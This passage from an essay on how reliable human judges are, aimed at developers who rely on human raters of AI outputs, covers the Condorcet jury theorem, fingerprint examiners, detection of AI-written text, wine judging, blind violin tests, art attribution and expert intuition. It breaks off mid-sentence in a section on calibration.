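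Developers can hire novices in large numbers, and several people often label the same output. The mathematical case for this goes back to the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, each has the same chance of being right, and one person's error doesn't make another's more likely. If that chance is above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter's chance is below 50%, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches zero.

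With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has the probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p is 60%, this comes to 21.6% + 43.2%, or about 65%. Larger groups move much further from the individual's figure:

| Chance that one voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 15% | 2% |

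An average score can hide which row applies. The novices in the experiment by Robson and colleagues were right on 59% of all pairs, which would put them in the upper row, but this average combines 70% on the matching pairs with 48% on the non-matching ones. If every pair were equally hard and the errors were independent, larger groups of these novices would recognise more of the true matches but also accept slightly more of the false ones. Similarly, under the theorem's assumptions, an AI error that fools 60% of novices will fool a panel of 25 about 85% of the time.

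### Pooled votes on fingerprints

*Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* (Tangen, Kent and Searston, 2020) tested this with 36 examiners from Australian police forces, who had 16 years' experience on average, and 36 novices. Every participant judged the same 48 pairs of prints. In 24 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 24 each paired a print with its closest look-alike from someone else, which the researchers found by searching a national database of about 67 million prints. Participants had 20 seconds for each of the first 44 pairs and unlimited time for the last four.

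The researchers formed the groups afterwards on a computer, by drawing examiners or novices at random and counting their votes on a pair, so the members of a group did not confer. For each pair they drew 2,000 groups of three, 2,000 of five, and so on up to groups of 35.

| | One examiner | Majority of examiners | One novice | Majority of novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds: true matches recognised | 71% | up to about 83% | 71% | up to about 90% |
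| 20 seconds: false matches accepted | 8.5% | 1% or less | 50% | about 50% |
| No time limit, groups of three: true matches recognised | 85% | 96% | 76% | 79% |
| No time limit, groups of three: false matches accepted | 2.8% | 0% | 60% | 79% |

Pooling judgments reduced both kinds of error among the examiners. Among the novices, it reduced only missed matches, and without a time limit it increased false matches. Individual novices accepted 60% of look-alikes when they had more time, compared with 50% after 20 seconds, possibly because a longer look gave them more points of resemblance to find.

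The untimed figures rest on very little data. Each participant judged only two non-matching pairs without a time limit, so each group made 72 judgments, three for each of the 24 pairs. Novices made about 43 wrong judgments (60%), and their majority was wrong on 19 pairs (79%). With a 60% error rate for individuals, Condorcet's formula gives a 65% error rate for the majority, or 15 or 16 pairs, and a difference of three or four pairs could easily be luck. The abstract also reports a smaller rise in the novices' false matches, of up to 11 percentage points. So the experiment supports the prediction that a majority of novices can do worse than one novice, but it doesn't establish by how much.

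The examiners' perfect score is just as fragile. Their 2.8% error rate is two mistakes in 72 judgments. Those mistakes happened to fall on different pairs, so two colleagues outvoted the mistaken examiner each time. If both had fallen on the same pair, the majority would have been wrong on one pair in 24, or 4%, which is worse than the average individual. The 20-second results are much more reliable because they draw on 22 non-matching pairs per person.

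Those results also show that extra votes help less when examiners' errors are not independent. The share of true matches that a majority recognised levelled off at around nine examiners and never went beyond about 83%. If each examiner had a separate 71% chance of recognising any true match, a majority of nine would have recognised 91% of them and a majority of 35 more than 99%. There must have been some matching pairs that most of the examiners failed to recognise, at least in 20 seconds, and adding votes from people who make the same mistake does not correct it. Tangen and colleagues compare raters to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error gets through only if the holes line up.

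Shared errors limit novices even more. In signal detection theory, averaging the impressions of n equally skilled judges multiplies d′ by √n if their errors are independent. With 20 seconds per pair, one novice had a d′ of about 0.55 and one examiner about 1.9, so 12 novices should have been enough to match an examiner. A majority vote loses some information because it counts strong and weak impressions equally, but 35 novices should still have been more than enough. The group's actual rates give a d′ of no more than about 1.3. Requiring more than a bare majority to accept a match would have reduced false matches but also rejected more true ones.

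The researchers also tried settling disagreements by following the group's most confident member or the one with the most years of experience. Suppose five people rate a pair at 7, 10, 9, 8 and 1 on a scale from 1 (sure the prints differ) to 12 (sure they are the same). The majority rule gives "same", because four of the five lean that way. The confidence rule gives "different", because the person who chose 1 is the surest. For examiners, the majority rule gave the largest improvement both with and without a time limit, followed by confidence and then seniority. Novices also did best by majority with a 20-second limit, but with unlimited time they gained more from the confidence rule. Their untimed majority accepted 79% of the look-alikes, which left plenty of room for improvement, though this too rests on the small untimed sample.

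A developer who adopts pooling may get less from it than this experiment suggests. The examiners did not know their votes would be pooled, and Tangen and colleagues warn that people who expect others to catch their mistakes may take less care. If so, each of three raters who know about the pooling may be less accurate than a rater working alone.

### Familiarity with the machine

Pooling people's judgments worked very well in one study of AI-written text, which most people are bad at identifying. In six experiments that *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites, 4,600 participants judged whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions, and they were right 50% to 52% of the time. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* tested specialists in their own fields and showed that knowing the subject doesn't necessarily help.

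Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for people who could recognise AI-written text more reliably. They first had five freelancers each read 60 non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers never used language models or did not use them for writing. These four recognised 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of roughly 0.1, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, who also did well. Together, the five frequent users recognised 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% or 4% of the human ones, a d′ of more than 3.

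These five then judged another 240 articles in four batches. The AI articles came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing, and OpenAI's o1-Pro, a model that works through a problem before it answers. For the last batch, the researchers compiled the clues the five readers had listed and told o1-Pro to avoid them. Over all 300 articles, the majority of the five was wrong only once, mistaking an o1-Pro article for human work. Nobody had trained the readers or told them which answers were right.

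One of the five recognised only 17% of the ordinary articles by o1-Pro, the newest model, and none of those it wrote to avoid the clues. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used plenty of both. The majority vote remained accurate because the others relied on different evidence. One noticed that the invented people were very often named Emily or Sarah, another looked at how an article flowed, and another at whether the quotations sounded like speech. Their mistakes therefore tended to fall on different articles, as Condorcet's theorem requires. The non-users looked for the wrong clues. They suspected any unusual word, while the frequent users knew which words these models overused.

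The relevant expertise was familiarity with language models, since the articles covered many subjects and the readers were not specialists in them. A developer needs a different skill to judge whether an article is correct, and Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy. Someone who knows that a model tends to invent neat quotations has good reason to check them, but finding out whether a quotation about a drug trial misstates the result still takes knowledge of drug trials or time to look it up.

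Five people are also a very small sample, and the models they faced date from 2024. Whether such readers could do as well against the models of late 2026 is uncertain. Models have clearly become better at detecting AI text. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five readers' clues, it still caught only 3% of the articles written to avoid those clues. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 36,427 documents, in which the models had no tools or samples to compare. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 English texts known to be human. This matched the performance of the commercial detector Pangram, whose maker employs one of the researchers.

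Familiarity seems to matter for models too. Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the writer of a text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by people it had rated as well known to it, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it had rated as unknown.

Recent evidence about human readers is more limited. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters were fairly successful at spotting survey answers that participants had produced with a language model. According to the paper, they succeeded mainly because participants made little effort to hide their use of the model, and this advantage will probably be temporary.

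*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026) reports a test with a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8. A student read 120 introductions to linguistics papers, 60 of them published originals and 60 Claude's versions of the same introductions. The student had guidelines for a standard scheme of ten steps that an introduction can take, such as reviewing earlier work and pointing out a gap in it, and a summary of how models and people differ in using them. On average, human authors use about five of the steps and models use six or seven. The student correctly identified 108 of the 120 introductions (90%) as human or AI, and cited the structure of the argument for almost every verdict.

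So a briefing can sometimes do what five weeks of fingerprint training could not, probably because the difference could be written down as a few tendencies to look for, whereas nobody has made such a list for the look-alike fingerprints. But this result comes from one reader, and the researchers had written the summary from the same collection of papers the test came from. The student also recognised all 30 introductions that Claude had written with the scheme's definitions in its instructions, but only 24 of the 30 that Claude had written from a plain request.

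## Consistency, agreement and accuracy: connoisseurs under blind test

Sadallah and colleagues could check their student's verdicts because they knew which introductions Claude had written. Nobody has an answer key like that for the best wine in a competition, or for the more tactful of two chatbot replies. People who organise judging in such fields therefore usually measure *reliability*, which is how closely a judge repeats a verdict on the same item, and *consensus*, which is how closely different judges agree about the same items. Neither guarantees *accuracy*, a close match between the verdicts and the ground truth.

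Suppose a firm asks accountants to mark a tax return written by a model, and a later audit finds that it deserved 6 out of 10. Ana gives it 9 every time she sees it under a new file name, because the layout impresses her, while her colleagues give it about 4. She is consistent, but she is wrong and nobody agrees with her. Ben waits to hear what the rest of his panel thinks and gives the same mark, which is 10 with Monday's panel and 7 with Friday's. He always agrees with his panel, but he is neither consistent nor accurate. Cara gives the return 3, then 9, then 6. Her marks are accurate on average, but they are inconsistent and differ from her colleagues' marks.

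Cara is accurate only in a weak sense. A firm that filed the return based on her second mark would have been badly misled, and most firms ask only once. Poor reliability limits the accuracy of single verdicts, and statisticians have known how to calculate that limit since the early 20th century.

### How far unreliability limits accuracy

Each mark has two parts. One is the judge's habitual mark for the item, meaning the average of what the judge would give it over very many separate occasions. The other is momentary error, which might come from tiredness or from the item just before. Reliability is the share of the variation in a judge's marks that comes from differences between habitual marks. It equals the correlation between the marks the judge gives on two separate occasions. If momentary errors have nothing to do with how good the items are, then

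correlation of marks with truth = √reliability × correlation of habitual marks with truth

No correlation can exceed 1, so a judge's correlation with the truth cannot exceed the square root of the judge's reliability. A reliability of 0.50 caps it at about 0.71, and a reliability of 0.25 caps it at 0.50. A judge can still fall far below the cap. Ana's marks may be almost perfectly reliable, but they won't correlate with the truth if good layout is unrelated to whether the tax is correct.

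Asking the same judge several times and averaging the marks raises the cap, because momentary errors partly cancel out. If a single mark has a reliability of 0.50, the average of four separate marks has a reliability of 0.80, which raises the cap from 0.71 to 0.89. But averaging doesn't remove a judge's habits, so asking Ana four times would achieve nothing.

Disagreement similarly limits a group's accuracy. If a large number of judges mark the same items, their average correlation with the truth cannot exceed the square root of their average correlation with one another. Judges whose marks correlate at only 0.30 can therefore correlate with the truth at no more than about 0.55 on average. One judge may be excellent, but then others must be worse, and the marks alone aren't enough to identify that judge. Most RLHF papers leave out agreement figures, which would be useful because low agreement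 shows that many of the raters must be inaccurate.

### Three glasses from one bottle

Wine competitions are a good place to measure reliability because an organiser can serve judges the same wine more than once without their knowing. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 judges this way each year from 2005 to 2008. The judges worked in panels of four, and each panel's flight of 30 wines included samples poured three times from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

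Judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked. One possible reason, which G. M. Pucilowski gives in *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years* (2019), a guide for new judges, is that an unpleasant smell or too much acidity is much easier to notice than a merit. Pucilowski ran the California State Fair's wine competition for 26 years. The fair required would-be judges to pass an exam that tested only their consistency. After eight to ten years of giving such tests, Pucilowski concluded that no wine judge is very consistent. The fair has since dropped the exam.

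Hodgson and Cao (2014), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, proposed a stricter test, which accredits judges who give similar awards to identical wines. Some judges could pass such a test by luck. Someone who chose gold, silver, bronze or no award at random, with equal probability, would give three glasses of one wine the same award about 6% of the time. If the test also accepted neighbouring awards, such as two silvers and a bronze, the pass rate would rise to 34%. Repeating this looser test with four different wines would cut the chance of passing all four to just over 1%. Hodgson and Cao calculated the odds for several definitions of "similar" and applied the test to results from a major competition. Few judges passed, and many of those who failed had long careers in the wine trade.

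Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, found that wine judges were on average substantially less consistent with themselves, and agreed substantially less with one another, than judges in medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. In every field, judges agreed with themselves more than with one another, and individuals varied greatly. Ashton found little support for regarding wine judges as experts.

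Part of that gap may come from the wines. Reliability depends on how much the items differ as well as on how steady the judge is. If a judge's habitual marks have a variance of 4 across the wines and the momentary errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. If the same judge tastes more similar wines, and the variance of the habitual marks falls to 1, reliability drops to 0.50 even though the judge is as steady as before. Producers presumably enter wines they are proud of, so the differences between them are small. This partly excuses the judges, but it doesn't make the medals more informative, since a competition is meant to tell good wines from slightly better ones.

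The best evidence in the judges' favour comes from Australia. Gawell and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, collected scores from 571 people, three-quarters of them winemakers, who took an advanced tasting course over a period of 15 years. The organisers hid duplicates in large flights and asked for an overall score out of 20. Most tasters gave the duplicates similar scores while spreading their scores widely across different wines, so their consistency did not come from scoring every wine alike. The correlation between a taster's two sets of scores was less impressive. It was statistically significant for two-thirds of the tasters on red wines and only half on whites, and a significant correlation can still be weak. The tasters also knew they were being tested, but not with which wines.

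Bodington (2017), in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates*, examined four tastings and reached a conclusion between those of the two camps. Judges gave hidden repeats closer ratings than chance would explain. About a third came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two-thirds within two ranks. This is compatible with Hodgson's results, because a judge may perceive something real in a wine and still move it from bronze to silver on the second tasting, a change that matters a great deal to the winery.

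### What a panel adds

A State Fair judge, defending the competition in *Wine competitions are they a hoax*, concedes that judges are fallible and says competitions use panels for that reason. The mathematics of averaging supports this argument, as do the Australian results, where combining three tasters' scores improved consistency for red wines, though less clearly for whites. But Hodgson found that only about half of the State Fair panels gave awards that depended solely on the quality of the wine.

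The procedure Pucilowski describes also makes the panel's agreement hard to interpret. Judges tasted and scored in silence, then read out their scores, discussed them and could change them. Pucilowski says that never changing a score is a worse offence than changing one too readily, and expects a judge who has given a "silver plus" to move up to gold as soon as any colleague gives one. Discussion may correct an oversight, such as a fault one judge missed. But it also makes the final scores agree more closely than the judges' impressions did, so the agreement is no longer independent evidence about the wine. Any remaining disagreement is not visible in the medal, since a silver can result from one gold, one silver, one bronze and one vote for no medal.

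Pucilowski's test for spotting a poor judge also applies outside wine. A judge who gives only bronzes and silvers is never far from the rest of the panel and can always move up or down to match it. Such a judge looks dependable on any measure of agreement but does almost nothing to help find the best wines. Paying AI raters according to how often they match their colleagues encourages the same habit, because a rater who reports a subtle error the others missed loses money.

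### Scoring a judge without an answer key

A measure of skill should therefore reward judges for separating different items as well as for repeating themselves. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* explores one for fields that have no agreed right answers, a common situation for experts, since people consult them because nobody else knows the answer. It is the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, or CWS, named after the statistician William Cochran and the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau:

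CWS = variation between different items / variation across repeats of the same item

Suppose three raters each score three model-written answers out of 10, then score the same answers again a week later. The short answer is right, the medium-length one is partly right, and the long one is wrong.

| Rater | Short, right | Medium, partly right | Long, wrong | Variation between items | Variation across repeats | CWS |
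|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the content | 9, 8 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Scores erratically | 9, 6 | 4, 7 | 5, 2 | 8 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Rewards length | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 9, 8 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |

The rater who checks the content gives the three answers average scores of 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5, and the overall average is 5.5. The squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9. Their sum, doubled because each answer has two scores, is 36. Dividing by 2, the number of answers minus one, gives 18. Each of the six scores lies 0.5 from the average of its pair, so the squared distances within pairs add up to 1.5. Dividing by 3, the number of pairs, gives 0.5. The index is 18 divided by 0.5, or 36.

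If a rater's scores were unrelated to the items, CWS would be close to 1 in a long test, but in a test this short it could easily reach 1.8 by chance. When every item appears twice, reliability can also be estimated from CWS as (CWS − 1)/(CWS + 1). The estimate is about 0.95 for the rater who checks the content. For the erratic rater it is 0.28, which means that rater's scores can correlate with the truth at no more than 0.53. A rater who gave every answer a 7 both times would be perfectly repeatable but would have no CWS, because the numerator and denominator would both be zero.

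A high CWS shows that someone is applying a rule consistently, but the rule may be irrelevant. This is the main objection to the index, and the last row of the table illustrates it. The rater who rewards length has the same index as the rater who checks the content, but ranks the answers in exactly the opposite order. The Australian tasters may be a mild example of this problem. Gawell and Godden suspect that they were more consistent with reds because they could use the depth of colour as a guide to quality. Colour does tend to go with flavour in red wine, so the rule has some basis, but a producer who deepened the colour and changed nothing else might still gain points.

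Psychologists have tested the CWS index on tasks where they knew the right answers. They had 12 experienced golfers putt from several distances towards a mark on a mat, and calculated the index from how far each ball rolled, without using the position of the mark. The golfers' CWS ranking correlated at 0.68 with their true accuracy. Among 20 students doing hard sums in their heads, the correlation was 0.46. Closeness to the group's average did better with the golfers, at 0.89, but the task favoured consensus because all the golfers could see the mark and knew how to aim at it.

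A developer can easily use the index by slipping repeated items into a rater's queue. The results will show which raters are erratic or approve everything. The developer still needs some items with known answers to find raters who consistently reward the wrong feature.

### Old violins and new ones

Knowing where something comes from can change how a judge perceives it, sometimes for the worse. In Pucilowski's early years at the State Fair, judges knew which region each wine came from. One panel tasted 30 to 40 Cabernets from Napa Valley, California's most famous wine region, and gave no golds, complaining that the wines weren't good enough for Napa. By contrast, many violinists believe that no new violin can match the sound of those that Antonio Stradivari and other Italian makers built centuries ago, though almost no players can afford one.

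In an experiment published in 2012, violinists played new violins and old Italian ones without knowing which was which. They generally preferred the new ones and could not reliably tell them from the old. The violinist Earl Carlyss objected that what made the old instruments great was "their power in a hall", which the player is badly placed to judge. The cellist Steven Isserlis, who plays a Stradivari, likewise wrote that the tone of these instruments seems to grow with distance.

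In the next experiment, *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014), ten first-rate soloists also tended to prefer new instruments and did no better than chance at identifying the old ones. Each had two 75-minute sessions and chose the violin that would best replace their own on a coming tour. Six chose a new violin and four chose a Stradivari. That split could easily arise by chance, so it is weak evidence that soloists prefer new violins, but it is much stronger evidence against an overwhelming advantage for the old ones. If 80% of such soloists would have picked an old violin from this set, the chance of four or fewer out of ten doing so would be under 1%.

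In *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins*, Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2017) tested how well violins projected, or carried through a concert hall. They seated 55 experienced listeners in a 300-seat hall near Paris, and 82 visitors to an instrument exhibition in an 860-seat hall in New York. In each city they compared three new violins with three Stradivaris in all nine pairings. Soloists wore modified welders' goggles and played behind a screen that let the sound through, alternating between the two violins of a pair so that listeners heard each one both before and after the other. Listeners in both cities found that the new violins projected better, and in Paris this was true with and without an orchestra. The New York listeners also said which violin they preferred, and clearly favoured the new ones.

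To test whether listeners could recognise an old violin, the researchers had seven soloists in Paris each play their own instrument with the orchestra for about three minutes. The 39 listeners who guessed the age of all seven violins were right 122 times out of 273, or 44.7%. For five of the violins, the answers were consistent with guessing. For the other two, most listeners got the age wrong. With only seven violins, those two are enough to pull the total below half, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that listeners hear age and misinterpret it, as the poetry readers seem to have done with authorship.

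These judges failed in a different way from the wine judges. In New York the soloists and the audience agreed almost 90% of the time on which violin of a pair they preferred, so they were evidently responding to the same qualities. But they were inaccurate about the violins' age, which is a matter of record. The experiments show that the qualities violinists enjoy are not a reliable sign of an old Italian instrument. They don't show that violinists are poor judges of whether a violin sounds beautiful, since there is no record to check those judgments against.

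The belief that Stradivari violins are quiet up close but powerful at a distance may also have misled the soloists. In private sessions before the Paris concert, several who favoured one Stradivari rated its projection well above its loudness at the player's ear, but listeners in the hall found that it carried less well than the two best new violins. Only a handful of ratings support this interpretation, though they fit the general result that violins that sounded louder to the player also tended to carry further.

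The sample is the main weakness. Fritz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few violins and cannot know how well these represent the rest. The selection in New York also favoured the new violins. Makers submitted 15, and blind trials reduced them to three, including the one that soloists had chosen most often in Paris. The three Stradivaris were not selected this way. One had come ninth out of 12 in the soloists' preferences in Paris, where the researchers had included it mainly for its strong sound, and the other two were the only additional ones available. The New York test therefore compared some of the best new violins on offer with whichever Stradivaris the organisers could borrow. The results are enough to refute the claim that no new violin can match a Stradivari, but they can't establish that new violins are better on average.

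The test setting also limits the result. Listeners judged projection from solo passages of about ten seconds and orchestral ones of up to twenty, and a player may need much longer to learn what an unfamiliar violin can do. Letting soloists play their own instruments solved that problem for the guesses about age, but not for the preference comparisons. Soloists also have to be heard above an orchestra, whereas most violinists have to blend into one, and a violin that carries less may suit them better.

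### The attribution of paintings

Blind tests are fairly easy to run in a concert hall, but disputes about paintings usually reach the public as scandals. In the 1920s the Berlin dealer Otto Wacker sold a series of supposed van Goghs, which he said came from a Russian owner who had to remain anonymous. Several leading specialists certified the paintings without proof of where they had come from. One was Jacob Baart de la Faille, who was compiling the standard catalogue of van Gogh's work. In January 1928 the last four pictures arrived for an exhibition at the Cassirer gallery, and its managers, Grete Ring and Walter Feilchenfeldt, noticed that they looked wrong. Investigators eventually identified 33 suspect paintings, all from Wacker.

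The specialists had agreed, wrongly, about Wacker's pictures before the exhibition, and afterwards they stopped agreeing. De la Faille declared all of the pictures fakes in November 1928, then told the court in 1932 that five were genuine. The critic Hendrik Bremmer defended at least nine and Hans Rosenhagen 14, while Julius Meier-Graefe admitted he had made a mistake. Technical evidence was more damaging to Wacker. Chemists found a resin that sped up drying and that no genuine van Gogh contained, and a Dutch restorer found the wrong pigments. The court sentenced Wacker to 19 months in prison. But the technical tests still relied on connoisseurs to identify which paintings were genuine. One restorer used X-rays to show that the technique of Wacker's pictures differed from van Gogh's, and a painting used in that demonstration was declared a forgery in the 1970s.

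People often cite the Getty kouros for the opposite lesson. The J. Paul Getty Museum in California bought this statue, a standing nude youth in the ancient Greek style, in 1985 after a long scientific examination. A geologist had found a surface layer that seemed to need many centuries to form. Several art historians, including Federico Zeri and Evelyn Harrison, had sensed almost at once that something was wrong. The statue's ownership papers later proved to be forged, and further research cast doubt on whether the surface layer showed its age. Malcolm Gladwell's book *Blink* made the case famous as a victory for the trained eye. But a genuine looted statue can also come with forged papers, and for years the museum's own label read "Greek, about 530 B.C., or modern forgery". Opinion has since moved firmly towards forgery, partly because of the style, so the evidence that the connoisseurs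 were right comes partly from other connoisseurs' judgments.

Such cases prove that eminent specialists can be wrong and that a quick impression can be right, but they don't show how often either happens. Suppose two specialists have each certified 20 fakes, but one examined 200 fakes and the other examined 25. Their false-approval rates are 10% and 80%, even though they made the same number of mistakes. The fakes that a specialist correctly rejected are rarely publicized. We also don't know about the undetected fakes still hanging in museums, or what a dealer or a student would have said about the same pictures.

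Mistakes in the other direction come to light even less often, because a genuine work that an expert has dismissed may disappear from view. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Art Authentication by the Crowd* recounts an exception from 2015, when a New Jersey auction house valued a painting at $700 and rival bidders who suspected it was a lost Rembrandt pushed the price to about $1 million. Without those bidders, the error would probably have gone unnoticed. Because wrongly rejected works are so rarely identified, it is also hard to say whether the Wacker affair made de la Faille better at recognising forgeries or merely stricter. In 1930 he published a list of 174 van Goghs that he considered false, and we would need to know how many of them were genuine to tell.

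In a Leiden University experiment described in CODART's *Authentication by the Crowd* (2016), 23 young adults with no background in art looked at 50 landscapes by the 17th-century Dutch painter Jan van Goyen. The researchers told them only that one artist had painted them all. The participants then saw 50 new landscapes, 25 by Van Goyen and 25 similar ones by other artists, and said whether the same artist had painted each one. They were right 56.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant improvement on guessing. According to the Leiden Psychology Blog, the researchers looked over the same 100 paintings and could not tell the Van Goyens from the others themselves.

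The participants accepted 58% of the real Van Goyens. CODART reports that they rejected 43% of the works linked to other named artists, but the overall score is possible only if they accepted 43%. They must have wrongly accepted about 45% of all 25 paintings not by Van Goyen. If a painting had a 50% chance of being a Van Goyen, their acceptance therefore raised that chance to only about 56%. Still, nobody had told them what to look for, so looking at 50 examples had taught them something about the style.

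The researchers suggest that a crowd trained in this way could help with disputed attributions, and they sensibly propose weighing its votes by its accuracy on undisputed pictures. If 75% of the crowd attribute a doubtful picture to an artist, that is good evidence when the crowd is right about 80% of the undisputed pictures, but very weak evidence when it is right about 52%. They also expect very large numbers of participants to reduce the error. But some paintings by other artists fooled most of the participants, and adding votes would help no more with those than it did when novices judged look-alike fingerprints.

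Forgery is an even harder problem. The test included some anonymous works "in the manner of Van Goyen", and participants accepted these as genuine 58% of the time, as often as the real ones. The overall figures imply there were only a handful of such works, so the match may be partly luck. But we would expect it if participants had learned to recognise a style, which a good imitator shares with the artist. Art historians had also decided which paintings counted as real Van Goyens, so if they had misattributed one, a participant who correctly disagreed would have lost a point.

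## When experience makes a judge accurate and well calibrated

A nurse who checks newborns for infection has far more opportunities to learn from mistakes than an art historian who attributes paintings, even if both have worked for 30 years. The nurse finds out whether a suspicion was right when the blood test comes back, while the art historian may wait decades to find out whether an attribution was right, or may never know.

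*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that differences of this kind determine whose intuition deserves trust. The two psychologists had started from opposite experiences. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it. They generally chose well. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each one would perform, even after the training school's statistics showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

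They nevertheless agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The field must contain observable cues with stable links to what is true or will happen. The judge must also have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick, unambiguous feedback. If either condition fails, experience can make judges more confident without improving their judgments.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could recognise life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and worked out which cues they were using. Some of the cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

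A cue can be regular enough to learn from without predicting every outcome. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets win more often over time. By contrast, the political scientist Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-range political forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than the experts, because events on that scale are too complex for anyone to predict.

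Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. One doctor in the early 20th century had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

### Fields where experts do well and badly

By the early 1990s, researchers had published both admiring and dismissive accounts of experts. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the conflict to the fields they had studied. Those who studied decisions had mostly chosen experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had chosen fields like physics, whose subject matter stays the same. Shanteau's review sorted occupations by how well their experienced members performed:

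| Good performance | Poor performance | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists | Nurses |
| Chess masters, test pilots | Stockbrokers, intelligence analysts | Physicians |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | Court judges | Auditors |
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | College admissions officers, personnel selectors | |
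| Photo interpreters | | |

The occupations in the first column mostly deal with things rather than people's behaviour, and with problems that recur. A grain inspector often sees the same defects, and someone can test the sample. An admissions officer meets each applicant once and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

Experts who perform poorly in this table may still outperform novices. Kahneman and Klein point out that researchers who admire experts tend to compare them with their peers, while sceptics compare them with the best available formula. A psychiatrist could outperform every novice and still do worse than the formula. Colleagues' approval is not enough to prove skill, because they may nominate someone as an expert on the basis of credentials or reputation. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, therefore require superior performance that the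 expert can reproduce.

In a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, formulas predicted better than professionals in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in only eight. Kahneman and Klein explain that people have trouble finding weak cues and even more trouble applying them consistently, and they don't conclude that the professionals were incompetent.

In one experiment, inconsistency made clinicians less accurate. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, and built a formula for each clinician that predicted their diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they gave the cues the same weights but applied them consistently. A reward model also imitates people's judgments, so it may be more consistent than any of the raters it learned from.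 However, such imitation removes only the inconsistency. If raters habitually prefer long answers, the reward model will learn that preference too, and apply it more consistently than they did.

### How AI rating measures up

Raters of AI outputs get plenty of practice, since a contractor may compare dozens of answers in a day. Feedback is the problem, because no step in ordinary RLHF tells the rater which response was actually better. Both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions vary greatly with the kind of output:

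| What the rater judges | Are there dependable cues? | How could the rater learn the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a program gives the right totals | Yes, in the code and its results | By running thorough tests, within minutes |
| Whether a tax return is correct | Yes, in the accounts and tax rules | From an audit, perhaps years later and usually never |
| Whether a research idea will work | Some, but mostly weak | By carrying it out, which may take months |
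| Whether a reply will help someone in distress | Some, but mostly weak | By following the person for months, without knowing what a different reply would have done |

The first row is the most hopeful for a developer, who could supply the missing feedback by running a long series of tests after each verdict and showing the rater the result. Kahneman and Klein expect people with some talent to develop skill eventually when the cues are valid and the feedback is good. The frequent ChatGPT users who were so good at recognising AI-written articles had received something similar to this feedback through their work, because they had spent a long time with text they knew a model had written.

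For the tax return, the cues exist, but raters would learn the answers too late to improve much. The developer would have to train them on returns that auditors have already examined. Even immediate feedback would help less with the last row, because so much besides the reply affects how the person fares.

Rating can also create misleading feedback, because the model changes in response to the votes. If raters take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, the next version will probably sound more confident, and they will approve more of its answers. The higher approval rate will seem to confirm their judgment, even though their own votes helped produce it.

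Shanteau's distinction between fixed and changing material suggests another difficulty for people who rate AI outputs, which is that they may have to relearn the cues just as those cues become useful. Wheat has much the same defects from one decade to the next, but a new model may make different mistakes from the one it replaced a few months earlier.

### Calibration

A developer can live with a fallible rater more easily if the rater knows which verdicts are doubtful. *Calibration* is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right. A perfectly calibrated judge satisfies this condition at every level of confidence c:

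share of verdicts that are right, among those given with confidence c = c

Suppose a rater gives 100 verdicts and says each time that the chance of being right is 90%. A calibrated rater would be right about 90 times. If this rater is right only 70 times, then

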